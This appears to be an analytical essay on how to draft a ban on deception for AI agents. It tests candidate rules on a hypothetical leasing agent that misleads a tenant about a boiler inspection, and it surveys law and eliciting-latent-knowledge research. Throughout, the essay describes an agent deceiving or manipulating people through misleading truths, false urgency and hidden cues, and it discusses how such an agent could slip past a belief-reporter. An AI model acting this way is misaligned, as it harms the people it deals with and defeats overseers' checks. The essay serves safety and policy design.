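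Negligence law avoids this by holding people to what a reasonable person would have foreseen. A driver who hits a cyclist because he never looked can't defend himself by saying he never saw her. Likewise, if a tenant asks about an inspection and is told about an engineer, any English speaker could foresee that the tenant will think the engineer inspected the boiler.

| Case | If the ban requires an intended false belief | If any false belief counts | If the speaker should have foreseen it |
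|---|---|---|---|
| An agent with no belief-like variable mentions the engineer | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Steffi mentions a talk on "Lewis" and Paul thinks of the wrong one | Allowed | Forbidden | Depends on what she knew about Paul |
| A receptionist sincerely reads out a card that is wrong | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed unless she had reason to doubt it |
| A persuader makes dozens of claims without checking them | Allowed | Forbidden if one misleads | Forbidden |

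Negligence usually also depends on the cost of being careful. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a rough test, under which someone is careless if they skip a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of harm multiplied by its size. Suppose the reply has a 0.8 chance of misleading the tenant, which would cost her £500. The expected harm is £400, and adding "but only to read the meter" costs nothing. But if the agent may count the landlord's lost profit of £600 as a cost of honesty, misleading her counts as reasonable. The drafter has to exclude any gain that depends on the tenant's mistake. Otherwise the ban becomes a goal that the agent can weigh against the landlord's profit.

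A foreseeability test can also forbid too much, because a long, honest answer will probably mislead someone. If each of 37 claims had an independent 2% chance of being misunderstood, the chance of at least one misunderstanding would be 1 − 0.98³⁷, or about 53%. The drafter could limit the rule to matters that the person asked about or that would change her decision. The inspection in the boiler case meets both conditions.

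A rule of this kind forbids both deceit and carelessness, which most people regard as a lesser wrong. It also doesn't answer an eliminativist, since nobody can foresee a false belief in someone who has no beliefs. But even an agent that forecasts only signatures could take reasonable care by running the behavioural test of belief on each reply before giving it, so an agent that could do this and doesn't is careless in the same way as the driver who never looked.

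## Influence that changes behaviour without creating a false belief

An agent that avoids causing false beliefs can still get a tenant to sign a lease by other means. It can raise her confidence without convincing her of anything, or influence her through fear, time pressure or cues she never notices. If these methods also wrong her, a ban on causing false beliefs protects her from only some of the ways an agent can wrong her.

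### Credences that fall short of belief

Suppose the tenant had arrived more suspicious, with a credence of only 0.1 that someone had inspected the boiler. The agent says, truthfully, "This landlord has people in all the time," and her credence rises to 0.4. She doesn't believe anyone inspected it, so she has no false belief. But the change could easily decide whether she signs. Say the flat is worth £100 more to her than her next-best option if someone has inspected the boiler, and £50 less if nobody has. Before the remark, signing is worth 0.1 × £100 − 0.9 × £50 = −£35 to her. Afterwards it is worth 0.4 × £100 − 0.6 × £50 = £10.

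Krstić and Saville (2019), in *Deception (Under Uncertainty) as a Kind of Manipulation*, argue that one can deceive an uncertain person by manipulating her response, without adding a false premise to her reasoning. The suspicious tenant fits this description, because she could reasonably think "someone may have inspected it" both before and after the remark. Krstić (2023), in *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception*, incorporates this point by defining misleading someone as causing a false belief or a less accurate credence.

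A common way to measure the accuracy of a credence is to subtract it from 1 if the proposition is true, or from 0 if it is false, and square the result. Nobody has inspected the boiler, so the figures for the tenant are these:

| Change in her credence | Squared error before | Squared error after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| From 0.4 to 0.9 | 0.16 | 0.81 | 0.65 |

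This suggests another successor rule: *do not knowingly make a person's credences less accurate*. It forbids both the vague remark and the reply about the engineer, and nobody has to decide how high a credence must be to count as a belief in order to apply it. An eliminativist can't accept the rule as it stands, because she denies that people have degrees of belief, but she could measure credences by the bets a person would take.

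The rule must also cover true evidence that happens to mislead. Suppose the agent's records show only that a heating engineer called, and that nine in ten such calls include an inspection. The agent tells the tenant this, and her credence that there was an inspection rises from 0.5 to 0.9. If her call didn't include one, her squared error has risen from 0.25 to 0.81. The rule allows the remark because the agent didn't know it would mislead her. That seems right, since over many such calls the average squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. But "knowingly" would also excuse an agent that avoided looking at its records, so the drafter needs to extend the rule to what the agent should have known.

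The rule does worse when the agent knows that true evidence will mislead. Suppose a caller asks how many of the 20 flats in a building have had their boilers inspected. The answer is 19, but her friend lives in the one flat that hasn't, and the agent may not discuss individual tenants. An honest answer will make the caller more accurate about the building but less accurate about her friend's boiler, so the rule forbids it. The drafter could fix this by requiring the agent to leave people's credences at least as accurate as they would be after the fullest honest answer it is free to give. The agent could then say "19", but it couldn't tell the tenant about the engineer and leave out the meter.

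### Trembling on a safe floor

Accuracy rules also miss influence that doesn't change a person's credences. *Alief and Belief* (Gendler 2008) describes a glass walkway about 4,000 feet above the floor of the Grand Canyon. Visitors step onto it willingly, so they must believe that it will hold them. Yet one woman gripped the side and a security guard's arm, and didn't dare move towards the transparent centre.

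Gendler rejects several ordinary explanations for the woman's hesitation. The woman isn't trying to fool anyone, and she isn't deceiving herself, because she would readily say that the floor is safe. She hasn't forgotten that it is safe, or she would do more than hesitate. She isn't gambling either, because nobody who really doubted the floor would walk out over such a drop.

Gendler's explanation is that the woman has an *alief*, a state that bundles together a representation, a feeling and a readiness to act. Hers combines, roughly, the sight of a long drop, fear and an urge to get off. Gendler calls such states "associative, automatic, and arational". They can agree with a person's beliefs, but they are easiest to notice when they don't. For example, people who set their watches five minutes fast hurry when they look at them, even though they know the real time.

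The most useful example for a ban on deception is a study by the psychologist Paul Rozin, in which people watched an experimenter pour sugar from a single container into two bottles. They then chose which bottle to label "sucrose, table sugar" and which to label "not sodium cyanide, not poison". Both labels were true, but people were still noticeably reluctant to drink from a cup sweetened with sugar from the bottle marked "not poison".

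The landlord's agent could use the same effect to put the tenant off a rival's flat. "Carbon monoxide has never poisoned anyone there" may be true and still make her shudder. In conversation, the remark would probably also suggest that there had been a scare, and a ban on deception could cover that suggestion. But Rozin's labels can't have worked through such a suggestion, because people had seen where the sugar came from and had placed the labels themselves.

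The behavioural test of belief wouldn't detect this influence either. Suppose the tenant turns the flat down and would still do so after seeing the boiler's inspection certificate. Her choice then doesn't depend on what she observes about the boiler, so the test finds no false belief. The result was the same for the rent cut, which is a good reason to sign, so an agent relying on the test would treat a lower rent and a frightening word the same way.

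Gendler's critics doubt that alief is a single kind of state. Perhaps the woman on the walkway just has a perception, a feeling and an impulse that arrive together. Gendler replies that needing three words to describe the state doesn't show that it has three parts, and she suggests that beliefs and desires may have developed out of such bundles. Another objection is that her account allows the representation in an alief to be a full proposition, so an alief could have the same content as a belief. Others would say that the woman really believes the floor is dangerous, or is in between believing it and not.

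If this last suggestion is right, a ban on deception partly covers frightening someone, because frightening her partly consists in giving her a false belief. But the suggestion fits Rozin's study badly, because it implies that people half believed a bottle held poison after watching someone fill it with sugar. Gendler also holds that aliefs largely lack the distinction between how things seem and how they are, which a state needs to misrepresent anything. If she is right, the tenant's shudder can't be false, though it can be out of proportion to the danger.

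Gendler introduced alief partly to protect the notion of belief, since without alief much behaviour seems to conflict with what people believe. An eliminativist could still find alief easier to accept than belief, because neuroscientists might well keep the idea of a link between a sight, a feeling and a movement. She could therefore forbid an agent to exploit such links whatever she thought about beliefs.

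### Cues that people cannot report

Other influences don't even produce a feeling the person could name. In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States* (1978), written before he argued for eliminativism, Stich gave the name "subdoxastic" to states that help produce beliefs without being beliefs. He thought two features set beliefs apart. A person can normally become conscious of what she believes and report it. Her beliefs can also combine with almost any of her other beliefs to produce new ones, while a subdoxastic state can help produce only a narrow range of conclusions.

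Speakers of a language can tell at once when a sentence is ungrammatical, perhaps by using stored rules that they can't state. Suppose a speaker also believes that if one of these rules holds, the linguist Noam Chomsky is mistaken. She won't conclude that he is mistaken merely because she has the rule stored, but she probably will if she comes to believe it.

Stich also discusses an experiment in which the psychologist E. H. Hess showed men two almost identical photographs of a girl, one of them retouched to enlarge her pupils. The men regularly found her more attractive in the retouched photograph, but they couldn't say why, and most couldn't point to any difference. Stich grants that this is his least clear example, because some of the men might have noticed the pupils if asked about them. He relies on his other criterion instead. A man who believed that the girl's earlobes had also been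 enlarged would be unlikely to conclude that several of her features had been, because the information about her pupils isn't available for that inference.

This experiment involves no obvious false belief. The retouched pupils were larger, and the girl did look more attractive to the men. If the agent retouched the landlord's photograph in the same way, the tenant might trust him a little more without being wrong about anything she could name.

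Gilbert Harman drew the boundary of belief much more widely, arguing that even retinal stimulation counts as belief because people use it in inference. On that view, a ban on causing false beliefs would cover many optical tricks, including paintings that use perspective. Stich replies that if perception involves inference, this shows only that inference can involve states other than beliefs. A later essay, also called *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, challenges Stich's own test with the case of someone who can consciously judge that a rule of grammar holds but isn't disposed to combine it with her beliefs about Chomsky. Stich's two features of belief, conscious access and integration with other beliefs in inference, then give opposite answers. For a rule about influence, conscious access seems more important, because a person can't question or resist a cue she doesn't know is there.

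Hess's method relied on someone knowing about pupils, but more recent methods let a computer find the cue. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran and colleagues (2023) used tiny changes to photographs that make an artificial network misclassify them. They showed people pairs of altered pictures and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, though neither contained one. People picked the picture altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 levels on a scale of 0 to 255.

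Participants in that study were forced to choose and had almost no other information, so the effect might vanish in a real decision. Later that year, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo reported much stronger effects in *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*. They altered images using networks trained to resist such attacks, and could shift what people reported seeing towards a category chosen in advance. Both studies show that an optimiser can find cues that influence people by working on a network, with no theory of what those people believe, though neither shows that an altered photograph could get someone to sign a lease.

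### Repetition and hurry

*Inside Deception*, a short paper by Masters, Sarkadi and colleagues in Alon, Barnby and colleagues' *ToM4AI 2026*, gives a rough idea of how many deceptive techniques work mainly by means other than creating false beliefs. The researchers asked experts in fields from cybersecurity to marketing to examine 21 factors known to help in deceiving people. Five seemed mainly to conceal the truth and six to create false beliefs. The other ten seemed to trigger reflexive, poorly considered action. The sorting is tentative, and it doesn't measure how often people use each technique or how well it works. Still, on this sorting, a ban that covered only the creation of false beliefs would miss the main effect of more than two thirds of the factors.

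One of the two factors the experts studied closely was repetition, which mainly affects belief. Hearing a claim again makes it feel truer, even when it is blatantly false. The second hearing has the largest effect, and each later one adds less. A Bayesian might defend some of this effect, since a trusted source that keeps repeating a story may be more likely to be right. But if the agent repeats a claim five times based on the same record, the tenant has no more evidence than she had after the first time.

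The accuracy rule stops the agent from repeating a falsehood, but it has an odd result when the statement is true. If someone had inspected the boiler, the agent could keep saying so until the tenant stopped asking sensible questions, because each repetition would bring her credence closer to the truth.

The other factor was urgency. Masters and colleagues adopt a formula that best fitted the judgements of 197 people in an earlier study:

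time pressure = *J* × (time required − time available) ÷ time required

*J* converts the result to whatever rating scale people used. Suppose the lease takes 40 minutes to read, and at 11:50 the agent tells the tenant that another applicant will take the flat at noon. The fraction of the reading time she lacks is (40 − 10) ÷ 40 = 0.75, or 7.5 on a ten-point scale. The agent has lied if there is no other applicant, but if there is one, everything the tenant believes may be true and she still signs without reading the clause about repairs.

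Masters and colleagues want to use such formulas in a system that makes the same mistakes a person would and warns that someone may be deceiving her. An agent could use the same formulas to decide when to mention the other applicant.

The wording and timing of true statements matter in the same way. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, point out that selective disclosure can change a person's decision even if every disclosed fact is true, and that emotional displays can affect how people negotiate. An artificial agent can seem warm or confident whether or not it is good at its job, so the tenant may learn little from its manner about whether to rely on it.

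### What the EU AI Act forbids

European law already has a rule that doesn't depend on false belief. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, prohibits selling, supplying or using an AI system if all of the following hold:

- The system "deploys subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques".
- It does so "with the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" of a person or group.
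- It distorts their behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision".
- They therefore take a decision "that they would not have otherwise taken".
- The result causes, or "is reasonably likely to cause", someone "significant harm".

Because of the words "or the effect", nobody has to show that an agent aimed at the distortion, which matters when the agent's model of people doesn't include beliefs. The European Commission's guidelines, also from February 2025, describe deceptive techniques as presenting false or misleading information, which would cover the true remark about the engineer. They exclude lawful persuasion and count financial and psychological harm as well as physical injury. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the courts can settle what the article means.

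The boiler case meets most of the conditions. The agent gave misleading information, the tenant couldn't make an informed decision, and she signed a lease she would otherwise have refused. It is less clear whether she suffered "significant harm". A boiler that leaks carbon monoxide would surely qualify, but a few hundred pounds in repairs might not. The article would be even harder to apply to retouching the landlord's photograph, since someone would have to show that the retouching changed her decision.

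The harm condition makes the article narrower than a ban on deception, which forbids misleading the tenant even if the boiler turns out to be sound. In other ways the article is much wider, because it covers techniques that create no false belief. It still relies on folk psychology, because applying it requires judging what the tenant would have decided if she had been informed, and being informed about a boiler at least partly means having true beliefs about it.

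### One ban or two

A drafter who wants to protect the tenant from such influence could keep the deception ban narrow and add a separate rule against manipulation. She could instead write a single ban on influence that bypasses a person's reasoning, which would replace both rules.

The single ban would be simpler, but it could miss the boiler case because the agent didn't bypass the tenant's reasoning. She asked a sensible question, heard an answer that sounded relevant and drew the conclusion most people would draw. The agent relied on her to reason well from evidence it knew would mislead her.

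Perhaps the drafter could forbid manipulation in general and treat deception as one kind of it. Krstić and Saville would support this, since they hold that deception is covert manipulation. Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, argues that the two only partly overlap. In one of his examples, a stranger asks a grumpy man whether the street leads to the market, and the man, who doesn't want to talk, says "No clue!" although he knows. The man has lied, but Cohen doesn't think he has manipulated anyone, because manipulating people involves playing on something in their psychology and he only wanted the stranger to go away. An agent that said "No idea" to end a conversation about the boiler would be doing much the same, and a rule against manipulation alone might permit it.

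Cohen's examples of manipulation without deception are stronger. A mother asks how her daughter can do this to her after all the sacrifices she has made. The daughter sees exactly what her mother is doing and gives in anyway. This mother hides nothing, whereas Radim Bělohrad had argued that every manipulator hides his intentions and so deceives people about them. Although one could call her behaviour coercion instead, Cohen finds this implausible for similar cases, such as doctors who prescribe a company's drugs because its charming sales representatives have flattered them with attention, since nobody would say that the representatives had forced them.

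Cohen's case of the blue pills is less clear. A company colours its tranquillisers blue because people associate blue with calm, and customers come to think, falsely, that the pills are stronger than a rival's orange ones. Cohen denies that this is deception, because a colour can't be true or false. Others reply that intentionally causing a false belief is deception, however the belief is caused. The accuracy rule avoids this dispute because it forbids the company to make its customers' credences less accurate by any means.

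The table compares the rules on some of these cases.

| What the agent does | Ban on causing false beliefs | Accuracy rule | Ban on bypassing reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says "An engineer came last week" | Forbidden | Forbidden | Arguably allowed |
| Moves a suspicious tenant from 0.1 to 0.4 | Allowed | Forbidden | Arguably allowed |
| Uses a true but frightening phrase about a rival's flat | Allowed, if it suggests nothing false | Allowed, if it suggests nothing false | Forbidden |
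| Retouches the landlord's pupils | Allowed, unless she forms a false belief about him | Allowed, unless her credences about him get worse | Forbidden |
| Passes on a real deadline | Allowed | Allowed | Unclear, since she needs to know it |

No column forbids everything a tenant might reasonably object to, which favours having two rules. The deception rule should cover credences as well as beliefs, because the suspicious tenant loses out in the same way as the original tenant.

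The two rules also suit different degrees of strictness. The accuracy rule can work as a firm constraint because one can compare what the tenant thinks with what the agent's records show. There is no such comparison for manipulation, and much harmless influence also bypasses reasoning. As Cohen says, nobody regards a smile as manipulation. He also describes a woman who asks a neighbour recovering from a stroke to build her a shelf. She needs one, but her real aim is to strengthen his sense of his own worth, which she does by appealing to his pride in his carpentry. An agent under an absolute ban on bypassing reasoning couldn't do this, and might have to avoid a friendly tone. A threshold of harm, like the one in the AI Act, would allow such things, but it would also allow many small manipulations for profit.

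Another way to separate them is to ask whether the influence would still work if the agent explained it. The agent could rerun its forecast, this time assuming that the tenant has been told, "I mentioned poison because the word puts people off." If she would then take the rival's flat, the phrase's effect depended on her not understanding it. This test would catch many hidden cues, but not the mother's appeal to guilt, which works openly. Cohen also mentions evidence that placebos can help patients whose doctors have told them that the pills are placebos, and few people would want to forbid that. Distinguishing the placebo from the appeal to guilt seems to require knowing whether the person wants others to influence her in this way. Wanting is a propositional attitude too, so an eliminativist's doubts about the deception ban apply equally to a rule against manipulation that relies on what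 people want.

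## How a ban could be carried over to a new model of people

Even if the tenant has a state that the word "belief" refers to, the agent has to find that state again each time it replaces its model of people. Its developers could give it a translation from the old model to the new one, or train a second system to read beliefs out of the new model. Or they could stop looking for beliefs and judge a reply by whether it is true, by what reasonable people would take from it, or by whether the tenant would later object. The accuracy rule and the function-based rule still require a search, because both refer to states of the tenant.

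### Translating an old goal into a new model

Developers often give an agent its goal as a utility function, which assigns a score to each state in the agent's model of the world. If the agent then adopts a better model, the scores still apply to the states in the old one. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gives the example of an agent whose goal is to keep a room at a certain temperature. The agent understands temperature as the movement of atoms, but then adopts a quantum model that may not include atoms.

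De Blanc's solution maps each new state to the old states. The map can be uncertain, so a new state might correspond to one old state with probability 0.7 and another with 0.3. The new state's score is the average of the old states' scores, weighted by these probabilities.

He chooses the map by looking for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that let either model stand in for the other. If one translates a new state into the old model, predicts an action's effect there, and translates the result back, the result should be close to what the new model predicts. Matching states should also lead to the same observations. A program searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total mismatch.

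In a small example with invented numbers, the old model gives the tenant two states, doubting that anyone inspected the boiler (D) and believing that someone did (B). Hearing about the engineer puts her in B, and hearing that he only read the meter puts her in D. The agent observes only whether she then asks for the certificate, which she does with probability 0.9 in D and 0.1 in B. Since nobody has inspected the boiler, B scores −10 and D scores 0. The agent's new neural model has three states.

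| New state | What puts her in it | Chance that she asks for the certificate | Matching old state | Translated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N1 | Hearing about the meter | 0.9 | D | 0 |
| N2 | Hearing about the engineer, half the time | 0.1 | B | −10 |
| N3 | Hearing about the engineer, the other half | 0.1 | B | −10 |

The map back sends D to N1, and B to N2 or N3 with equal probability. To check the match from N1, we translate N1 to D, and a remark about the engineer turns D into B. Translating B back gives N2 or N3 with equal probability, as the new model predicts. Every other check also works, so the mismatch is zero. If the ban is a strict constraint, the agent can rule out any reply that leads to N2 or N3 while its records show no inspection.

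In de Blanc's own example, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. It thinks the corridor has four places, then discovers it has five. The best map from ten searches matched each end in the new model to the same end in the old one and split the new middle place about evenly between the two old middle ones, so the agent still wanted to stand at the right-hand end.

### When nothing in the new model matches well

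If one number changes, so that a tenant in N3 asks for the certificate half the time, treating N3 as half D and half B would fit, because 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. But the engineer remark leads to N3 half the time, so it would seem to leave her doubting a quarter of the time, which it never does in the old model. The program can reduce one error only by increasing the other, and may give N3 a score between 0 and −10. Yet a tenant in N3 might be completely convinced and want the certificate only for her insurer.

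The old model also has no state for a tenant who stops asking because the landlord has cut the rent. The closest state it has may be B, and the translated ban would then forbid the rent cut.

The search returns the closest map it finds, however poor. If the old model had described people as possessed or not possessed, the program would have found the nearest neural match for possession. The method measures the mismatch, and a large one is a warning, but de Blanc sets no limit on how large it may be. That leaves Lewis's problem of how close a fit must be unsolved. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it isn't practical for large models. It also assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same.

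He considers avoiding translation by defining the goal in terms of what the agent perceives, since that doesn't change with the model. He finds this unsatisfactory because the agent's perceptions are only a proxy for what the developers care about. A rule that no tenant may complain would survive any change of model, but the agent could obey it by misleading tenants who never find out.

### Reading beliefs out of the agent's model

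De Blanc's method requires an old model that already contains beliefs. An agent that learned about people only from neural data never had such a model, so its developers would need another way to find out what its model of people contains.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu 2021) illustrates this problem with an AI system that guards a diamond. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible action, and humans pick the predictions that look good. A thief might swap the diamond for a fake that looks the same on camera. To predict that picture correctly, the system must somehow have registered the swap. Christiano and colleagues want to train a "reporter", an extra part of the network that answers questions using the internal activity of the part that makes the predictions.

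The obvious method is to train the reporter on cases where humans are sure of the answer, but two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases. A *direct translator* infers from the predictor's activity whether the diamond is there, while a *human simulator* predicts what a person watching the video would say. Their answers differ only when something fools the person, which is when the reporter matters most.

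In the tenant's case, developers might show conversations to human labellers, ask them what each tenant believed, and train a reporter on their answers. A direct translator would compute the tenant's credence from her neural state and surroundings. A human simulator would predict the labeller's answer from the transcript. Suppose that in 20 of 1,000 training conversations a tenant politely says "Lovely, thanks" while still doubting the agent, and the labellers think she is convinced. Only the direct translator would be marked wrong on those 20, so training would favour the simulator. An agent that searches for replies that lead to signatures may then find some that mislead tenants without any labeller noticing, and the simulator would not flag them.

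The developers could ask the tenants instead. Christiano and colleagues consider something similar, in which the person who secretly tampered with the camera supplies the labels. This defeats a reporter that copies an ordinary observer, but not one that draws the best conclusions it can using human concepts. What a tenant says is better evidence of her beliefs than a labeller's guess, but a reporter trained on her answers may learn only what she would say, and so miss the doubts of a tenant who says the boiler is fine but sleeps with the window open.

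Another idea is to penalise complicated reporters. A human simulator must contain a whole model of how people reason, whereas a direct translator needs only a way to compute a few human concepts. But the simulator stays the same size as the predictor grows, while the translator may keep getting longer, so the simulator could eventually be simpler. Penalising slow reporters faces a similar difficulty but is more promising, because a translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. Christiano and colleagues try several other penalties and find no complete solution.

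One of their examples of a mismatch is close to the agent's. They imagine an AI system that forecasts society using unfamiliar principles about memes, without referring to what any individual believes. They think one could still translate those principles into predictions about individuals, but that training might produce the simulator instead. They also limit themselves to plain questions that aren't "philosophically fraught", such as where the diamond is. What a person believes is a harder question, because there may be no clear right answer for the reporter to give when someone half believes something.

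### Eliciting knowledge in 2025 and 2026

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) have since tested ways to extract information that language models conceal. They trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One model, for example, wrote replies suited to a female user but denied knowing the user's gender. The most effective techniques worked only from the model's text. The researchers wrote the beginning of a response, and the model revealed the secret as it continued.

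Other methods look inside the model. *MechELK* (2026) finds internal features that seem to carry knowledge, tests whether they have the expected causal effect, and then elicits the knowledge. It reports identifying hidden knowledge in 78.3% of cases where the model's answer was wrong or evasive. That is useful for an audit, but a ban that relied on it would have gaps, and an agent optimising for signatures might find them.

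Training can also change how the model reports. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona within the model to reveal information stored in it, instead of training an outside decoder to interpret the model's activity. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a model under evaluators of differing quality, in the hope that it will later answer as it would for an ideal evaluator.

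This work is about the knowledge in a language model, not about reading a person's beliefs out of a neural model of her. Cywiński and colleagues could also check their results because they had planted the secrets themselves, but nobody has an independent record of the tenant's credence to check a reporter against.

### Judging whether the sentence is true

A drafter who doesn't trust any translation can write a rule about what the agent says. Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, call a system honest if it says only what it believes, and truthful if it says only what is true. They would start with truthfulness because one can check it without deciding what it means for an AI system to believe something. An honesty rule would also give a system an incentive to believe any falsehood it gains from saying.

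No system can be right about everything, so Evans and colleagues propose banning only "negligent falsehoods", statements that AI systems of the time should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. They chose not to judge statements by the harm they cause, because harm is hard to trace and some victims never realise they were deceived.

Like any ban on false statements, the standard forbids the agent to invent an inspection but allows the true remark about the engineer. Evans and colleagues worry about systems that say whatever is most likely to make a sale. A system barred from making false statements can still make true but misleading ones, and it will if those sell best.

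The drafter could extend the standard to what a statement implies. The remark about the engineer, given as an answer to the tenant's question, implies that he inspected the boiler. But this implication depends on what listeners would take from the remark, so the drafter would no longer be judging the sentence alone.

### Judging what a reasonable tenant would take from it

US consumer law has judged sellers this way for decades. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), in its 1983 *Policy Statement on Deception*, counts a practice as deceptive if it meets three conditions:

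- A representation, omission or practice is likely to mislead the consumer.
- The consumer is acting reasonably in the circumstances.
- The matter is "material", meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer does or chooses.

The FTC considers the overall impression instead of each sentence separately. If reasonable people could take a claim in two ways and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. A seller isn't liable for every misunderstanding, however. Some people may think all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but selling pastry under that name doesn't deceive them.

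The boiler case meets all three conditions. The agent left out the meter, and the tenant had asked about an inspection, so she could reasonably take the engineer's visit to have been one. The FTC presumes that information about safety is material. The test is what a practice is *likely* to do, so it doesn't matter whether the agent succeeded. Telling her the truth later might not help the landlord, since a deceptive first contact can break the law even if the buyer then learns the facts.

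The test depends on what consumers think, and the 1983 statement mentions "false beliefs". It doesn't depend on what the agent's model contains or, in general, on what the agent intended. An eliminativist could use consumers' answers and choices in place of their thoughts and beliefs. For example, she could show the conversation to 100 people, ask them whether anyone has inspected the boiler, and count how many say yes.

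A more serious weakness is that the test concerns reasonable people in general, while the agent can model one tenant in detail. Suppose her father fitted boilers and always said "the gas is on" when he meant that a boiler had passed its inspection. The agent finds that these words make her sign, although nobody else would take them to mean anything about an inspection. The FTC judges a practice aimed at a particular group, such as children or the terminally ill, by its effect on a reasonable member of that group, but this helps less when the group is one person. The FTC also presumes that an interpretation is reasonable if the seller intended it, but an agent with no belief-like variable may not have intended any interpretation.

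The FTC is now considering how the test applies to AI systems. In July 2026 it proposed a policy statement on companies that distort a system's outputs for undisclosed ideological aims, with comments open until the end of that month. The FTC says in its announcement (2026) that such companies could be deceiving consumers who expect accuracy. According to Mondaq's *The FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026), the proposal distinguishes deliberate design choices from errors caused by the technology's limits, which don't by themselves break the rule. It isn't obvious which category the landlord's agent would fall into, because nobody designed it to mislead tenants but someone did choose to reward it for signatures.

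Noble and Tsukayama (2026) object in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. Evans and colleagues raised a similar worry in 2021, that political interests might capture whatever body judges what AI systems say. The danger is real when that body judges claims about contested history or politics, but much smaller when it judges whether anyone inspected a boiler.

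The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has also suggested that developers should be liable for what they instruct agents to do. The Straits Times' *US trade commission chair suggests AI developers should be liable* quotes him as refusing to describe agents as having "wills and desires of their own". An eliminativist could agree with him. Holding the landlord or the developer responsible would not require deciding whether the agent has intentions, though the landlord might reply that he told it to fill the flat and never told it to mislead anyone.

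### Asking whether she would object

The last option is to forbid any influence that the person would object to if she learned how and why the agent had used it. The FTC comes close to this when it says that consumers suffer an injury if they "would have chosen differently but for the deception". But a person can object to an influence that didn't change her choice. The tenant might have taken the flat anyway because it is near her work, and still be angry that the agent misled her.

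She would almost certainly object to this explanation: "You asked about an inspection. I knew there hadn't been one, and I mentioned the engineer because that made you more likely to sign." The test would also rule out the retouched photograph of the landlord if she minded it. It can allow a placebo that the patient is glad to have taken and forbid the mother's appeal to guilt if her daughter resents it. An eliminativist can treat objecting as something people do, such as complaining or asking for their money back.

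The result then depends on who answers. If the agent waits for the tenant to answer, she may have signed by then. If it explains itself before she signs, it has told her the truth, and the misleading reply no longer has a purpose. So the agent will usually have to predict her answer, which makes it the judge of its own conduct. Its developers could use a separate model or a panel of tenants instead, but a panel may not mind the same things she does.

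The agent can also influence the answer. It could say "I mentioned the engineer because you seemed worried", which might be true and would probably draw fewer objections than the full explanation. It could even gradually persuade the tenant that all landlords talk like this. Her view may also change over time without the agent's help. People paid $1 to call a dull task fun later said they liked it, and a tenant who has moved in may similarly decide that she never cared about the certificate.

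To limit this, the developers can decide in advance what the explanation must state, for example what the person asked, what the agent's records showed, what the agent said, how its forecast changed and who gained. They can also ask how she would have responded *before* the conversation, so that the agent can't benefit from changing her mind. But the explanation itself must not mislead her, so this test can't completely replace a rule against deception.

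People also object to things that don't wrong them. A gambler, for example, may resent an honest warning that kept him out of the casino. The drafter could address this by disregarding objections to true and complete information that bore on the person's choice. A very trusting person may not mind being misled at all, and she is harder to protect because the rule gives her only as much protection as she would ask for.

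### The boiler case under each approach

| Approach | What someone has to identify | Verdict on "An engineer came last week" | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Blanc's translation | Which new states match the old state of believing | Forbidden, if the match is good | It may return a map even when nothing matches well |
| A trained reporter | The tenant's credence, from the agent's model of her | Forbidden, if the reporter is a direct translator | The reporter may learn what people would say about her |
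| No negligent falsehoods | Whether the sentence is true | Allowed | True sentences can mislead |
| The FTC's test | What a reasonable tenant would conclude, and whether it affects her choice | Forbidden | It may miss a reply that misleads only her |
| Later objection | How she would respond to a full explanation | Forbidden, if she would object | The agent can steer the explanation, or her |

These approaches fail in different cases, so developers can use one to check another. If a reporter finds no false belief, but 80 of 100 people who read the conversation say that someone inspected the boiler, the reporter is probably wrong. The check is weaker for a remark about the gas that means something only to this tenant. A panel would see nothing wrong with it, so someone other than the agent would have to ask her what she took it to mean before she signs.
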